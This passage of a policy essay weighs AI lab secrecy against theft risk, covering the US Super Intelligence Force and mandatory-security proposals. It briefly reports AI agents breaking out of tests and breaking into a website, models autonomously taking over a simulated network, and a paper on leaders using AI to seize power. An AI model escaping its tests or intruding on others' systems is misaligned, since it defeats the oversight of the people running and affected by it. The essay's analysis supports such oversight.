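Aschenbrenner illustrated the value of secrecy with a story from 1940. The physicist Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor running. Fermi's result was a single number, and publishing it might have corrected Bothe's mistake. Many algorithmic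 secrets are similarly short results that a competitor could use to learn which approach works.

He did not think companies could keep out a determined state on their own. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, strict vetting of staff, secure rooms for research, and constant testing by the National Security Agency.

The main objection in 2024 was that this was out of proportion to the threat. His forecast that AI would soon be important to national security has held up well. His fear of theft is harder to judge, because nobody has publicly shown that China took a frontier lab's main secrets. Chinese companies have also learned from American models by distilling them, which guarding buildings cannot prevent.

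Meanwhile, attacks that once needed a skilled team have become cheap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, less than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumed in 2024 for the weakest attackers.

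A real lab would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which nobody was defending. A setup error also gave the models extra access, and the institute tested them with their safeguards off. Even so, labs can no longer assume that only a wealthy state could afford a serious attempt, which strengthens the case for better defences whatever one thinks of China.

### What a lead is worth if someone can steal it

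In response to the worry about speed, Aschenbrenner argued that if security slowed American labs by 10%, the country would still keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over its rivals, but it would have no advantage if they stole everything.

Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of a foreign rival and both advance at the same speed. If the rival steals the lab's know-how, it needs two months to put it to use, so the lead shrinks to two months. The lab can carry on as before, with a 50% chance of a theft within the year. It can also adopt measures that cut the chance to 10% but slow its research. (All the figures are invented.)

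| | No new measures | Measures that cost 10% of speed | Measures that cost 30% of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after a year without a theft | 9 months | 7.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Chance of a theft | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Lead after a theft | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Average lead | 5.5 months | 7.2 months | 5.1 months |

In this case, the lab should clearly adopt the measures that slow research only a little, but not the others. If the chance of theft without new measures were below about 25%, the lab would do better on average to skip even those. People who disagree about security may therefore agree on this reasoning but differ in their guesses about how likely a theft is and how much the measures slow research. Neither number is public, and labs may not know them either.

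The example makes theft look more damaging than it often is, because it assumes that the rival can use what it stole. A rival with a fifth of the lab's chips would need 15 months for a training run that took the lab three. It would also need engineers who can adapt code written for another company's machines and find out why a run has failed, and much of that skill isn't written down. A single theft also reveals only what the lab had done by that day. To stay close, the rival has to steal again or do good research itself.

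The atomic bomb is a useful precedent here too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet test came four years later, largely because the country first had to find uranium and produce plutonium. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

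Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, and a thief needs far more of them to train a model from stolen code than to run one from stolen weights. The argument about a stolen lead is therefore strongest when weights are stolen, or when the know-how goes to a state that already has chips and researchers. It is weak for a country with few chips and researchers, unless it can also hire the people it needs.

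### The official view and the Super Intelligence Force

US officials treated the arrest as a matter of national security from the first day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in the U.S. Department of Justice press release that it underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, called protecting American innovation in this field one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. President Trump had signed an order two weeks earlier to replace the older term, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.)

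Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office is prosecuting the case, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although the only charge concerns secret recording. The case was weak support for officials' statements in October, though they have good reason to worry about spying at AI companies.

Clayton's conclusion does not follow from the arrest either. A bugged conference room is a reason to guard conference rooms, but not obviously a reason to develop AI faster. Winning a race also benefits a country less if its results leak.

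He also argued for speed in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to known and unknown adversaries, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). This is reasonable if being first brings better defences, such as AI that finds software flaws before attackers do, and if adversaries don't steal the same AI a few weeks later.

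In the press release, Clayton also praised the new Super Intelligence Force, which he leads. Trump had announced the task force on 4 October, before the arrest, so it was not a response to the bugging. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

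The task force coordinates policy and does not guard laboratories. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and what the task force calls model control and accountability.

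The most important part for security is an incident-reporting system. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building it so that labs can give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders telling companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The same article says the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

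In November the task force met again, and Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing information about cyber threats. The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal trouble. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that a 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. If the law lapses, company lawyers may advise against sharing just as the government is asking for more of it.

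A reporting system might have changed OpenAI's response to the 2023 break-in, which the company did not report to the FBI. It would have done less to address the staff warnings, because an employee who thinks too many colleagues can read the code has no incident to report.

The task force has also drawn criticism for leaving out the cybersecurity agency CISA, which was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). An intelligence chief knows a lot about foreign spies, but CISA has more experience helping private companies fix their systems.

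### What heavy secrecy would cost

Tighter secrecy would slow research. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, resisted the army's wish to stop scientists from sharing their work with other groups. He held regular meetings where they could discuss the whole project, and many of them thought this openness helped them finish the bomb. His choice may have been right for a country in a hurry, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists there, spy for the Soviet Union.

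Outsiders would also find it harder to check what the labs are doing, because they can't judge a safety claim without seeing some of the information the company would like to hide. The best-known critics on this point are Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. They argued that the company cannot make AI safe on its own. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reported that the dismissals had raised questions about independent testing.

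Independent researchers have already found problems that companies had not disclosed. AI firms often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out of tests, and in some cases did so only because outsiders had found out first, according to Constantin's article on the task force. With stricter secrecy, some of those cases might never have become public.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that evaluators don't need to know the training method. A lab can let them test a model, read records of its behaviour and inspect its monitoring on the company's premises, as OpenAI began to do in November. This works if the lab separates facts about how to build a model from facts about what the model does. A company can have good security reasons for hiding a training method, but rarely for hiding that its agents broke into someone else's website. The two kinds of facts sometimes overlap,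 because a record of an agent's work may contain internal code. The company then decides what to remove.

Foreign-born employees would probably suffer most from a campaign against spies. Two days after prosecutors announced the arrest, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) appeared on the conservative site Hot Air. Its summary said that OpenAI had uncovered a spy, although prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. One unproven case is also no basis for estimating how many others there are.

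American AI research depends on researchers from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers working at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Strict vetting could push some foreign researchers out, since US security clearances normally require citizenship. A citizenship requirement would have excluded Alfozan, a permanent resident awaiting his citizenship interview, along with many honest engineers. Some people would accept that loss because of cases like Ding's.

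The United States tried something similar from 2018 to 2022, when the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Thinking about leaving is far short of doing it, and AI companies pay far better than universities, so their staff may be less likely to go. But a scientist who leaves for a foreign competitor takes the know-how that the campaign was supposed to protect.

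Labs can avoid much of this harm by basing access on a person's work rather than their birthplace. That would not have stopped Ding, so labs would also have to monitor the people who keep their access, and monitoring can easily become selective.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warned that a few leaders of a company or government could use advanced AI to seize control, especially if they alone had access to the best systems. Such leaders normally need the cooperation of many people, who might refuse or speak out. AI could replace those people, and strict secrecy would keep others from finding out. The paper recommends that companies tell outsiders what their models can do and how the companies use them. It still opposes weak security, because a thief could misuse the same systems.

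Recent appointments make this concern more concrete. Clayton already ran the intelligence agencies when he took over the White House's AI portfolio, which put him in charge of broad discussions of technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November the White House also chose him to lead its cyber office until the Senate decides on a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). There is no sign that Clayton has misused these positions. But if the state takes over protecting the labs, much of the job of watching both would fall to one official.

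### Proposals for mandatory security

The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented an accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that the task force was also meant to prevent excessive regulation. Clayton has said the task force will explore what steps Congress might take, so binding rules are still possible.

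In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, says that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust also require the companies to work with the government and others.

Several stronger proposals exist, and one is already law in Europe.

| Proposal or law | What it requires | Would it limit who can read code and research notes? |
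|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting standards from the Super Intelligence Force | Labs tell the government about breaches | No |
| Liability, as Senator Josh Hawley suggests | Developers pay for damage their systems cause | Only indirectly |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill of 2025 | The government tests advanced models before release | No |
| Amodei's outline for a federal law | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and government power to block risky training | Only if the assessments cover theft |
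| EU AI Act, in force | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | Partly, if regulators read it broadly |

Hawley argued for liability at a Senate hearing on 30 September: "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators were split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Liability works well in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim knows who caused the damage, but badly for stolen know-how. If a foreign state used a stolen training method to build a weapon years later, a court would struggle to trace the harm to an open folder at OpenAI.

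The Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, could create a new security problem. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for their code and model weights, and the department would then have to protect its copies as securely as the labs protect theirs.

Amodei's outline in the same November essay would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some merit, since a start-up may not be able to afford an inspection department as a large company can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most expensive models.

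A common standard would partly answer DePue. If every American frontier lab had to accept the same 10% slowdown, none would fall behind another as a result. They would still fall behind foreign competitors that ignored the rule, which is why the senators' disagreement about China matters so much. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has suggested making up for the slowdown by giving companies that meet strict security requirements faster permits and power connections for data centres in special zones.

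That offer would mostly protect weights and chips, because those are what a data centre holds. A rule about research notes and source code would have to regulate how a company organises its work. A modest version could require each lab to tell a regulator in confidence how many people can open its most sensitive code and how many need to. None of the proposals in the table would clearly require OpenAI to count these people.
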